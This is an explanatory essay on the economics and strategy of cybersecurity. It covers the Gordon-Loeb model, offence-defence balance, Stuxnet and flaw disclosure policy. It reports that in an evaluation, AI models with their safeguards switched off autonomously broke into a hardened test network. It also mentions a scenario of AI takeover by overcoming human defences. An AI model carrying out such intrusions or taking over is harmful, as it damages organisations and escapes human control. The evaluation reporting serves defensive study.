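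This argument's weak point is its reliance on punishment. Police can usually reach a burglar, but an intelligence officer working from a foreign capital has little reason to fear arrest. Lampson acknowledges that national security is different for this reason. A defender facing a foreign state therefore needs stronger protection than a householder does, or has to keep less that is worth stealing.

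### Security as speed bumps

In *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security*, an extended version of remarks to a 2003 conference, Andrew Odlyzko wrote that perfectly secure systems are impossible. Odlyzko compared security measures to speed bumps, since the measures only have to slow attacks down until other protections can work.

Odlyzko's main example was the fax machine. Anyone can copy a signature from one document to another, and the forgery is invisible on a fax. Businesses still came to depend on faxed signatures, and fraud stayed manageable. People did not use faxed signatures for the largest contracts, such as house purchases. Phone records showed who had sent what, and people questioned unexpected large payments.

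Odlyzko also pointed to road safety. Between 1980 and 2000, American road deaths per mile driven fell by more than half, but people drove 80% more, so yearly deaths fell only from about 50,000 to 42,000. Stricter speed limits would have saved more lives, but the public did not want them.

Speed bumps work only if other protections act in time. A bank may have days to question a strange payment, but attacks like the PaperCut campaign leave hardly any time to react. A delay that was long enough in 2003 may be too short when AI agents carry out the attack. Odlyzko was also reassured that poor computer security had not caused a giant disaster, but NotPetya has since weakened that evidence.

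### Working out how much to spend

Two economists at the University of Maryland turned this kind of trade-off into a formula. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company deciding how much to spend on protecting one set of information. Their model uses four quantities:

- L is the potential loss, meaning the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks.
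- v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
- z is the amount the company spends.
- S(z) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum reduces it to zero. The company then chooses z to make its total cost as low as possible:

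total cost = S(z) × L + z

Take a potential loss of $1,000,000 and a breach probability of 0.6, so that the expected loss without further spending is $600,000. Let the breach function be

S(z) = 0.6 ÷ (1 + z/100,000)

The table shows what different budgets achieve.

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $50,000 | 40% | $400,000 | $450,000 |
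| $100,000 | 30% | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| $145,000 | 24% | $245,000 | $390,000 |
| $200,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $500,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| $5,900,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $5,910,000 |

At the best budget, the last dollar spent saves one dollar of expected loss. By calculus, an extra dollar saves 6 ÷ (1 + z/100,000)² dollars. This equals one when 1 + z/100,000 is the square root of 6, or about 2.45, which makes z about $145,000. The chance of a breach is then 0.6 ÷ 2.45, or about 0.24.

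A sensible company would therefore stop spending on security while an attack still had almost a one in four chance of succeeding, because spending another $55,000 would reduce its expected loss by only $45,000. If it spent $500,000, it would be no better off than if it had spent nothing, and reducing the chance of a successful attack to 1% would cost almost six times the potential loss.

### The 37% rule

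The $145,000 is about 24% of the $600,000 expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of breach function, including this one, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For functions of the form used here, the limit is 25%.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. The best budget can approach 50% of the expected loss under the original assumptions, and almost 100% if one drops a technical smoothness condition.

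Willemson's counterexamples involve threats that enough money can remove completely. Later work proved that the 37% limit holds as long as each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the one before. The limit can fail when the last part of the spending eliminates the remaining risk. Suppose the company in the example could buy a redesign that removed the risk entirely. At $300,000, half of the expected loss, the redesign would be a better choice than partial protection, which has a total cost of $390,000. At $450,000, it would be a worse one. Perfect security was never the best choice in the original model because no amount of spending could remove a risk completely.

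The rule also assumes that the company already has basic protection, so that it pays no large fixed cost before its spending has any effect. The company must also care only about average losses and face a single threat at one moment. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes part of this by letting attacks arrive in clusters, which is closer to what happened with PaperCut. Gordon and Loeb also admit that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities, so a company may calculate a precise budget from numbers that are little better than guesses.

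### Catastrophes and attackers who react

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. Their model treats a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. This is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of clients, but not for a company that a $1 billion loss would bankrupt.

The answer also becomes less reliable as the loss grows. If the potential loss in the example were $100 million, the best budget would be about $2.3 million, and the chance of a breach would fall to about 2.4%. That result depends on how well the breach function describes very strong defences, which few organisations have ever built. Nobody can credibly estimate the potential loss for a power grid or a nuclear weapon.

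Another problem is that the model holds the chance of an attack fixed, while a real attacker may give up if the defences are good enough. Suppose an attacker would spend $200,000 on each attempt and gain $1 million from success. The attack pays only if it has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. With the $145,000 budget the chance is 24%, so the attacker goes ahead. If the company spends slightly more than $200,000, the attacker stays away and the company avoids the whole loss. Its total cost falls from $390,000 to about $200,000.

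The extra spending would be wasted against an attacker who stood to gain $10 million, because deterring that attacker would require cutting the chance of success to 2%, which would cost the company $2.9 million. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that following the original version often means spending too little. In some cases the defender does best to spend as much as the full potential loss.

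### Who pays for a breach?

The company in the example bears the whole loss. But in *Why Information Security is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that the people able to protect a system are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. When American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and fraud spread. American banks spent less on security but used the money better, so they had much less fraud.

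The Gordon–Loeb formula can show how much this matters. Suppose a breach still costs $1 million in total, but the company's customers bear $750,000 of that. A company that counts only its own $250,000 will spend about $22,000 on security and leave a 49% chance of a breach. The company saves money, but it and its customers together are about $122,000 worse off than with the $145,000 budget. If the company's share fell below about $167,000, it would spend nothing.

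Software makers face a similar temptation. Anderson explains that the first product to win many users often takes the whole market, so it can be rational to sell a program early and repair it later. Owners of hijacked devices have even less reason to act. Anderson wrote that they might pay $100 to protect their own computers but not $1 to stop those computers from attacking somebody else. How much security is enough therefore differs for a company and for the public, and rules about who pays for a breach can bring the two answers closer together.

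### When aiming for perfection makes sense

For some systems, even a small chance of failure is too much. Lampson gives the example of a nuclear missile, which an intruder must never be able to fire. No backup can undo a launch, and any lesson from the first failure would come too late. The same reasoning applies, with lower stakes, to the secret key a phone maker uses to approve updates for a billion phones.

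A determined attacker also searches for whatever the defender has missed. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million. After a year the attacker has found about one bug. The defender, with 10,000 times the effort, has found about 10,000, but this is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which do not match the stated testing times.)

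Anderson suggests two ways to defend a system without having to find every bug an attacker could find. One change may remove a whole class of flaws, as memory-safe languages do. Or developers can make the critical part of the system so small that they can find every flaw in it. Anderson doubted that large software companies would choose the second, because a small, strict core is harder to write programs for.

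Lampson's argument about cost is also weaker for software than for safe deposit boxes, because a bank has to build each vault from scratch, while a developer can copy a proved component for almost nothing. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, seL4's proof would have cost about $5 million, or half a cent per device if spread over a billion devices. Nor does such a component have to inconvenience users. Odlyzko attributes much of the success of SSL/TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, to users hardly noticing it.

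These arguments support aiming for perfect security in small, widely copied components, but only for the properties a proof covers. They do not extend to a whole organisation, because its staff, suppliers and settings change every week and cannot be copied. Complete security can also make a system unusable, as in Gordon and Loeb's example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground.

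### Turning "secure" into a claim that somebody can test

Lampson distinguishes between what a system is supposed to do, how it does it and whether it really works. Calling a system "secure" doesn't specify what it is supposed to do. A threat model specifies this by stating which attackers the system must withstand and what means those attackers have.

Nobody can test the claim that a phone is secure, but its maker can test the more specific claim that a thief with the locked phone, a month and $50,000 of equipment cannot read its messages. The maker can hire someone to try. If that person succeeds, the claim is false. Failure supports the claim less conclusively, since someone else with the same resources might succeed, but it is still clear what was tested.

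A threat model also shows which parts of a system have to work, and each added security rule gives the defender more to check. In one of Lampson's examples, the only rule for an office network is that its computers may browse the web but accept no connections from outside, so only the firewall has to work correctly. If the rule also forbids running downloaded software, the browser and its settings have to be correct too.

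In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a result that illustrates these points. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an imitation company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026) gives the test conditions in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Part of the threat model | In the Zero Energy test |
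|---|---|
| What the attacker must not get | Control of the Windows machines in the research network |
| Where the attacker starts | On a computer connected to the network, without login details |
| The attacker's means | An AI model with its safeguards switched off |
| Main defences | Separate corporate, management and research networks; signed or encrypted traffic; automatic protection on each machine |
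| What the test left out | Human defenders, real users and cloud services |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models had no ready-made route, so they did original research on the network's defences and built their own tools.

Under those conditions, the network was not secure against the two newer models. The result is much weaker evidence about a company with a security team, because nobody was watching for intruders in the test. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network from the start and skip the outer defences. An organisation can compare these conditions with its own to judge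 how worried to be.

Threat models go out of date as attackers' costs fall. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably obsolete. If an attack that once took a skilled team weeks now costs $168, an organisation that was secure in practice can become insecure even though its own systems haven't changed.

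### Catching an intruder before the damage

A break-in is usually only the start of an attack. Lampson lists three strategies besides keeping attackers out, all of which assume that some will get in. A defender can limit what those attackers can do, undo the damage, or catch and punish them.

Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial equipment, argues in *The Myth of the Adversary Advantage* that once inside, an intruder has to get past every later layer of defence unseen, so the defender needs to notice only one step. This contradicts the common claim that an attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time.

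If an intruder must take n more steps, and each has a chance d of setting off an alarm, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − d)^n

If an intruder must take ten steps and each carries a 20% chance of detection, the intruder stays unnoticed only 11% of the time, so the system can work well even when each alarm is quite poor. With three steps, the intruder stays unnoticed 51% of the time, so defenders gain by making the route from the first compromised computer to anything valuable longer.

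The formula assumes that the alarms fail independently. But an intruder who steals an administrator's password may look legitimate at every step, and one who disables the logging system defeats all the alarms that depend on it. An alarm also helps only if somebody responds before the damage is done. Some attacks have hardly any later steps. Spyware on a minister's phone can start copying messages at once, and a flood of traffic does its harm without the attacker entering the network.

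Dragos also argues that defenders have a home advantage because they know their own network and the intruder has to explore it. But some defenders don't know their own network, as the PHP2Shell emergency showed.

### Containment, recovery and spare systems

Containment limits how far an intruder can spread. If an organisation has 2,000 computers on one open network, a worm may reach all of them. If it divides them into 20 groups of 100 and blocks unnecessary traffic between them, a worm that starts in one group can reach only that group. Dragos recommends this partly because it works even against zero-days, and considers good design more important than patching. But these barriers would not have been enough against NotPetya wherever the same administrator password worked on both sides, so administrators also need separate accounts.

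Recovery reduces the harm an attack does rather than the chance that it happens. If a hospital loses $500,000 for each day that its systems are down, and good backups shorten a ransomware outage from ten days to one, the loss falls from $5 million to $500,000. This reduces the hospital's average loss as much as preventing nine out of ten attacks would. The backups have to be somewhere the attacker cannot reach, and the staff have to practise restoring them. As Lampson notes, recovery does not help with secrecy. If a thief copies patient records, the hospital cannot undo the disclosure by restoring its systems.

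A spare system can keep a service running while engineers repair the main one. It should run different software, or the same exploit may disable both. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of two independent systems, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if both hold the same secret files, the attacker has a 19% chance of stealing them, because breaking either system is enough. Lampson made this point about organisations that mix several kinds of computer hoping to be safer. Spare systems are therefore much more useful for a power station's controls than for an archive of secrets.

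### The NCSC's judgement on AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, but judged that ordinary good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap AI models with tools built for security testing, and exploited no new weaknesses. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, so they could find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

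This is good evidence that practical security is achievable against most of today's attackers, but weaker evidence about a major intelligence agency, whose intrusions often go unnoticed. "Good practice" is also a hard standard to meet, as the slow patching in Verizon's data shows.

AISI's result, published a week later, is compatible with this, although the two seem to conflict because Zero Energy followed much of the NCSC's advice. The November attacks mostly came from people with weaker models, and the test network had nobody to respond to an alarm. The NCSC wrote that the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those below its basic standards, but it thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

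The NCSC's advice after the test therefore asked organisations not only to patch internet-facing systems within hours, but also whether they could detect suspicious activity on those systems, isolate them and recover them. People may be too slow to do this against attacks that run at machine speed, and defenders cannot simply hand the work to AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent.

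The November judgement may not hold for long. The NCSC expects that during 2027, AI models anyone can download will match the abilities seen in the Zero Energy test.

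## Can spending on defence outrun a well-funded attacker?

Attackers and defenders will both have stronger AI models in 2027, and both will probably spend more on using them. The Gordon–Loeb model treats the attacker's strength as fixed, so it does not show who would gain when both budgets grow, which a defender facing a rival state needs to know.

Strategists often express the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, as a ratio of costs. If a state must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, objected that this ratio can change as spending rises. Invaders can go round a wall along half of a country's border. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection.

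### One hundred flaws and two searches

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this idea to zero-days. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and its developers add no more. The attacker and the defender search it independently, each has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that it found and the defender missed. Their average number is

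100 × p × (1 − p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the defender doesn't know about most of what the attacker finds. More spending by both sides then helps the attacker, until each side finds half of the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender finds so many flaws that more searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer secret ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where larger armies first help the attacker break through gaps in the line and later help the defender fill them.

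Even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker will probably still have one that the defender has missed, but finding it will have been expensive. To get one such flaw, the attacker must find 1 ÷ (1 − p) flaws on average, where p is the share the defender has found. That is two flaws when the defender has found half of them, ten at 90% and 100 at 99%. A defender who goes from 90% to 99% therefore makes each secret flaw cost the attacker ten times as much.

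The defender is everyone who wants the software fixed, including its maker, its users and outside researchers. One fix protects them all, while rival intelligence agencies have to search for flaws separately unless they share what they find. This helps defenders even against a very rich attacker.

When both sides spend more, the defender benefits in the end only if it can cover nearly every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would interfere with each other. They left phishing for later work. A company can hardly check every conversation its staff have, so more spending by both sides may keep helping attackers who deceive people.

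### When fixes lag behind discoveries

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Attackers and defenders may find the same flaws more often than chance would suggest, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might increase this overlap and so offset some of the early advantage those tools give attackers. The last few flaws may also cost much more to find than the first, although Garfinkel and Dafoe report that this does not change the basic pattern.

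New code helps the attacker. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side has independently found 90% of them, which leaves the attacker with nine that the defender has missed. A new release then adds 20 flaws. If the attacker searches the release first and finds half of them, it has 19 usable flaws until the defender catches up. Defenders can stay ahead only if they find most of the flaws in their software faster than developers add new ones.

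Slow fixes can do even more harm. Suppose that defenders manage to fix only half of the flaws they find. The attacker can then use

100 × p × (1 − p ÷ 2)

flaws on average, which is 37.5 when each side finds half of the flaws and 49.5 when each finds 90%. The number keeps rising as both sides search harder. If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, growth on both sides never starts to favour them.

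By November 2026, developers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. This suggests that spending on writing, testing and installing fixes would now do more good than spending on finding more flaws.

The two sides may also make very unequal efforts. If the attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender independently finds 10, the attacker will on average have 81 that the defender lacks. If the shares are reversed, the attacker will on average have one.

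### Organisations that hardly take part

Many organisations spend so little on security that the offence–defence balance is a poor guide to their risk. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Even a two-week policy would have been too slow for the PaperCut campaign, which began within days of the patch.

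Large companies can have the same problem. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a severe flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. It patched its systems within days but missed an old application, partly because it relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers working for the Chinese state got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until the end of July. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory, but the company had done neither.

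Murphy and Stone think neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. AI makes the gamble riskier by lowering the cost of an attack. As an invented example, suppose an attack on a small firm has a 10% chance of earning a $30,000 ransom, and so earns $3,000 on average. If the skilled work costs $5,000, no sensible criminal will try it. If an AI model can do the work for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the Zero Energy test, the attack becomes very profitable even though the firm's defences haven't changed.

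The PaperCut campaign fits this argument, and so does the NCSC's view that ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. These organisations lack that good practice. They also matter to a wealthy adversary, because a weak contractor may offer an easy way into a well-defended ministry.

Weak organisations get some protection without any effort. When Apple hardens its phones or Google hardens its cloud services, every customer benefits. A government that wants to protect small firms may therefore achieve more by paying to harden the products they all use than by urging each firm to spend more.

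### What Stuxnet cost

Many policymakers assume that attacking computers is cheap and defending them is expensive. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, tested this assumption on Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment plant. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows.

Slayton (2017) writes in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* that the attackers behind Stuxnet probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defence. Slayton's policy brief from the same year, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, explains why the attack was so expensive. To damage a centrifuge without being caught, the attackers had to know details such as how the plant's engineers controlled pressure. Engineers tend to keep such knowledge in their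 heads, so the attackers needed spies as well as hackers. Yet Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

The attack may still have been worth the money. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion, several times what the attack cost. Making an attack more expensive than its defence is therefore not enough to stop a state that badly wants the result. Slayton concludes that leaders on both sides were probably not thinking mainly about costs.

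Valeriano (2017) objected in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* that Stuxnet was probably an outlier, because it set an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. Slayton replied that influential cases are worth studying even if unusual, and acknowledged that the estimates give only orders of magnitude. One case cannot show what attacks usually cost, but it does disprove the claim that attacking is always cheaper than defending.

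It also suggests where defensive spending is most effective. Stealing files usually requires much less knowledge of the target than sabotaging machinery, so the same defences may protect a power station's turbines better than a ministry's secrets. AI could reduce what an attacker spends on hackers more easily than what it spends on spies. Slayton therefore argues that an offence–defence balance is meaningful only for a particular operation between particular adversaries.

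### Will AI favour the defender in the end?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, believes that defence will outrun attackers. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which superhuman AI takes over the world by 2030, partly by overcoming every human defence. He calls the "endgame" of cybersecurity "very defense-favoring". If everybody has excellent tools for finding flaws and proving code correct, developers will run them before releasing a program, and an attacker who later runs the same tools on it will find nothing new. This outcome is at the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Buterin's prediction is broader than Mozilla's optimism about Firefox because it covers all critical software.

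Buterin accepts that two kinds of flaw would survive. Some come from the difficulty of stating what people want, like the mistakes in specifications that proofs cannot catch. Others will remain in programs that nobody considers critical, because companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. This second group may be larger than Buterin suggests, since printing software hardly seemed critical before the PaperCut campaign. Buterin's main evidence is also thin, consisting of a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey that an AI tool compiled.

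The argument fails if one side's tools are far better than the other's. Buterin accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman flaw-finder would find many flaws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders against an AI takeover would probably lose if their own AI was six months behind. Tom Davidson answered in the same discussion that six months matters less if a takeover would also need physical infrastructure that takes years to build. An ordinary cyberattack does not have to wait for such infrastructure, so a six-month lead could matter a great deal.

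In 2026 AI companies tried to give that lead to defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber gave strong models to approved security teams first. The NCSC expects that during 2027 freely downloadable models will match the newest ones at breaking into networks. If they do, the lead will not last long.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because the same skills are useful to both. It says the outcome depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what standards apply to their use and which research receives funding. Like Chismon at the NCSC, it notes that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. It attributes this partly to the lack of a standard way to check that AI tools are reliable.

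The report's view in February that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks is already out of date. The two newest models in the Zero Energy test did so in every completed run. But the report's uncertainty about the balance between offence and defence is still widely shared. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that scholars seemed to lean towards offence but had no consensus.

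Buterin could be right about the long-run outcome, but attackers could still do well for years before then. In the model of 100 flaws, more searching helps the defender only after both sides have passed through the stage that most favours the attacker.

### Should a government fix a flaw that it could use?

Governments both attack and defend computer systems. An agency that finds a flaw in Windows can report it to Microsoft. A patch would protect computers in the agency's own country and stop rivals from exploiting the flaw, but it would also stop the agency from exploiting it.

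In the United States, officials decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a 2017 White House charter, intelligence agencies and the armed forces sit on a board with civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it would be for spying or law enforcement. They are supposed to reconsider the flaws they keep. Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can prevent disclosure. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had been through the process in an earlier year, but it has not reported how many it kept.

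American officials have long used a test called "nobody but us", which holds that keeping a flaw secret exposes Americans to little risk if only the United States could find or use it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. Few flaws in ordinary software are that hard to exploit, and an agency cannot look inside a rival's stockpile to check whether the rival has found the same flaw. EternalBlue also shows that a secret can be stolen even if no rival finds the flaw independently.

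In simple terms, keeping a flaw makes sense if

value of using it > chance that a rival gets it × damage the rival could do

Suppose a flaw gives an agency intelligence worth $50 million, and a rival who had it could do $500 million of damage. The agency should keep the flaw only if the chance of a rival getting it is below 10%. This is why the 2017 dispute over rediscovery rates mattered. Ablon and Bogart's figure of about 6% a year would favour keeping this flaw for one year, while the 13% that Herr, Schneier and Morris found would favour fixing it. A rival could also steal the flaw, and both risks add up the longer the agency keeps it.

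Schneier has argued for fixing flaws by default, because Americans, their allies and their rivals all run the same software. An agency that leaves a hole open in a rival's computers also leaves it open in its own country's hospitals. Murphy and Stone similarly conclude from EternalBlue that governments should not hoard exploits for software that American companies rely on. Slayton adds that a state does not need a stockpile of exploits to maintain its skills, because people who practise breaking into their own side's systems learn much the same things as people who attack an enemy's.

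The intelligence agencies reply that exploiting some flaws is the only way to learn about a terrorist group or a foreign weapons programme, and that rivals will not give up theirs in return. Since 2021, China has required software makers to report new flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, which may give its own agencies early notice of them. The agencies' case for secrecy is strongest for a few flaws in products that only an adversary uses, and weakest for a large stockpile of flaws in common software such as Windows.

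AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret in two ways. A rival with similar tools is more likely to find the same flaw, and an agency that discloses one can replace it more easily. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery could leave governments with fewer exploits. However, if software turns out to contain a great many flaws, fixing one protects hardly anyone, because the rival will have others.

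AI models now find thousands of flaws, and a board that discloses a few dozen a year could not debate each one. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in discoveries requires the United States to change how it decides which flaws to keep secret. The government has also set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the programme's promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

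### Geer's plan to buy every flaw

Geer's 2014 proposal is the most direct plan for eliminating adversaries' stockpiles of software flaws. The US government would offer ten times any competing bid for a flaw and publish every flaw it bought. High prices would attract more people to search for flaws, and publication would make each flaw worthless to anyone who already held it. Geer pointed out that the government would not need to know what weapons its adversaries had if it had a nearly complete list of the world's flaws. Sellers who refused to deal with Americans would risk someone else finding the same flaw and selling it first.

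Geer accepted that the plan would fail if flaws were dense, since taxpayers and software makers would then pay more and more without exhausting the supply. The scheme's rules would also let a rival drain the budget with bids it never expected to win, because the United States would have to pay $10 million for a flaw if the rival offered $1 million. A dishonest programmer could also add a flaw and have a friend sell it.

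AI has removed much of the reason for buying flaws. In 2014 skilled searchers were scarce, so it made sense to pay for more of them. A government can now search important programs itself, and Project Glasswing already does something similar at no charge to the software's developers. Getting flaws fixed and the fixes installed is harder than finding them. Thousands of reported flaws are still waiting for a fix, and publishing them all at once would give criminals a list of flaws to exploit. A modern version of Geer's plan would have to spend most of its money on repairs and delay publishing flaws until the fixes were ready.

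### Deterring attacks by making them fail

A defender who can deter an adversary from using its attack tools does not have to make all of them useless. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, rather than by threatening punishment. It may become more important as attackers become harder to identify and punish. Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as familiar tools and working hours.

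Suppose that an attacker gains G from success, pays C for each attempt and loses a further F if the attempt fails. With a chance s of success, the attack is worthwhile when

s × G > C + (1 − s) × F

The attacker in the earlier example stood to gain $10 million and risked only the $200,000 cost of the attempt, so a 2% chance of success was enough. If failure would also expose an exploit worth $5 million, the attacker needs a 35% chance. Monitoring that catches failed attempts can therefore deter attacks that barriers alone would not.

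Buterin also argues that an actor in a strong position may not risk that position on an attack that would probably go partly wrong, so defenders can deter such an actor without being able to stop the attack completely. This applies to a major state, which has allies, trade and secret operations to lose, but not to an anonymous criminal. If a criminal pays $168 per attempt and has nothing else to lose by failing, a $10 million prize is worth trying for even when the chance of success is only about one in 60,000.

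Valeriano doubts that denial can protect a whole country, because attackers have so many ways in, often through contractors or human error. Hardened military networks seem safer. Denial is probably most useful for a small number of isolated targets where an attack needs long preparation, as Stuxnet did, and least useful against attacks that a machine can keep repeating.

### What evidence would show that denial works?

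A year without detected attacks is weak evidence that hardening deters attackers, because the adversary may have had no interest, feared retaliation, respected an informal taboo on hitting civilians or got in unnoticed. If hardening does deter attackers, attempts should fall as well as successes, and fall more at hardened targets than at similar ones nearby. If attempts stay level while successes fall, the defence is blocking attackers without deterring them. If attempts rise elsewhere by as much as they fall at the hardened targets, attackers have only switched targets.

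The introduction of memory tagging on the iPhone 17 could provide a test. A charity with too few new phones for every journalist could give them out at random, and researchers could compare how often spyware makers target the journalists who received one and those with older phones. Without random assignment, the comparison would mislead, because people who expect an attack are more likely to buy the safer phone.

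Failed attempts are hard to count. Slayton asked an organiser of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise in 2015 how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers had not kept a record because doing so would have distracted the attackers, and they considered the exercise too artificial to give good data. Valeriano is more hopeful that researchers can build useful databases from public breaches. But victims keep many breaches secret, and successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts.

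AI has made part of this easier to measure. A test like AISI's can record every step a model takes, so researchers can add one defence at a time and see how much it raises the cost of a successful attack. This measures denial but not deterrence, because the model is instructed to attack whether or not the attack is worthwhile. The best evidence of deterrence would come from attackers' own records. Researchers have already studied the internal workings of the ransomware group Conti. If a message in such records showed that the group had dropped a target because it was too hard, that would be direct evidence. Intelligence agencies presumably write similar assessments, but may keep them secret for decades.
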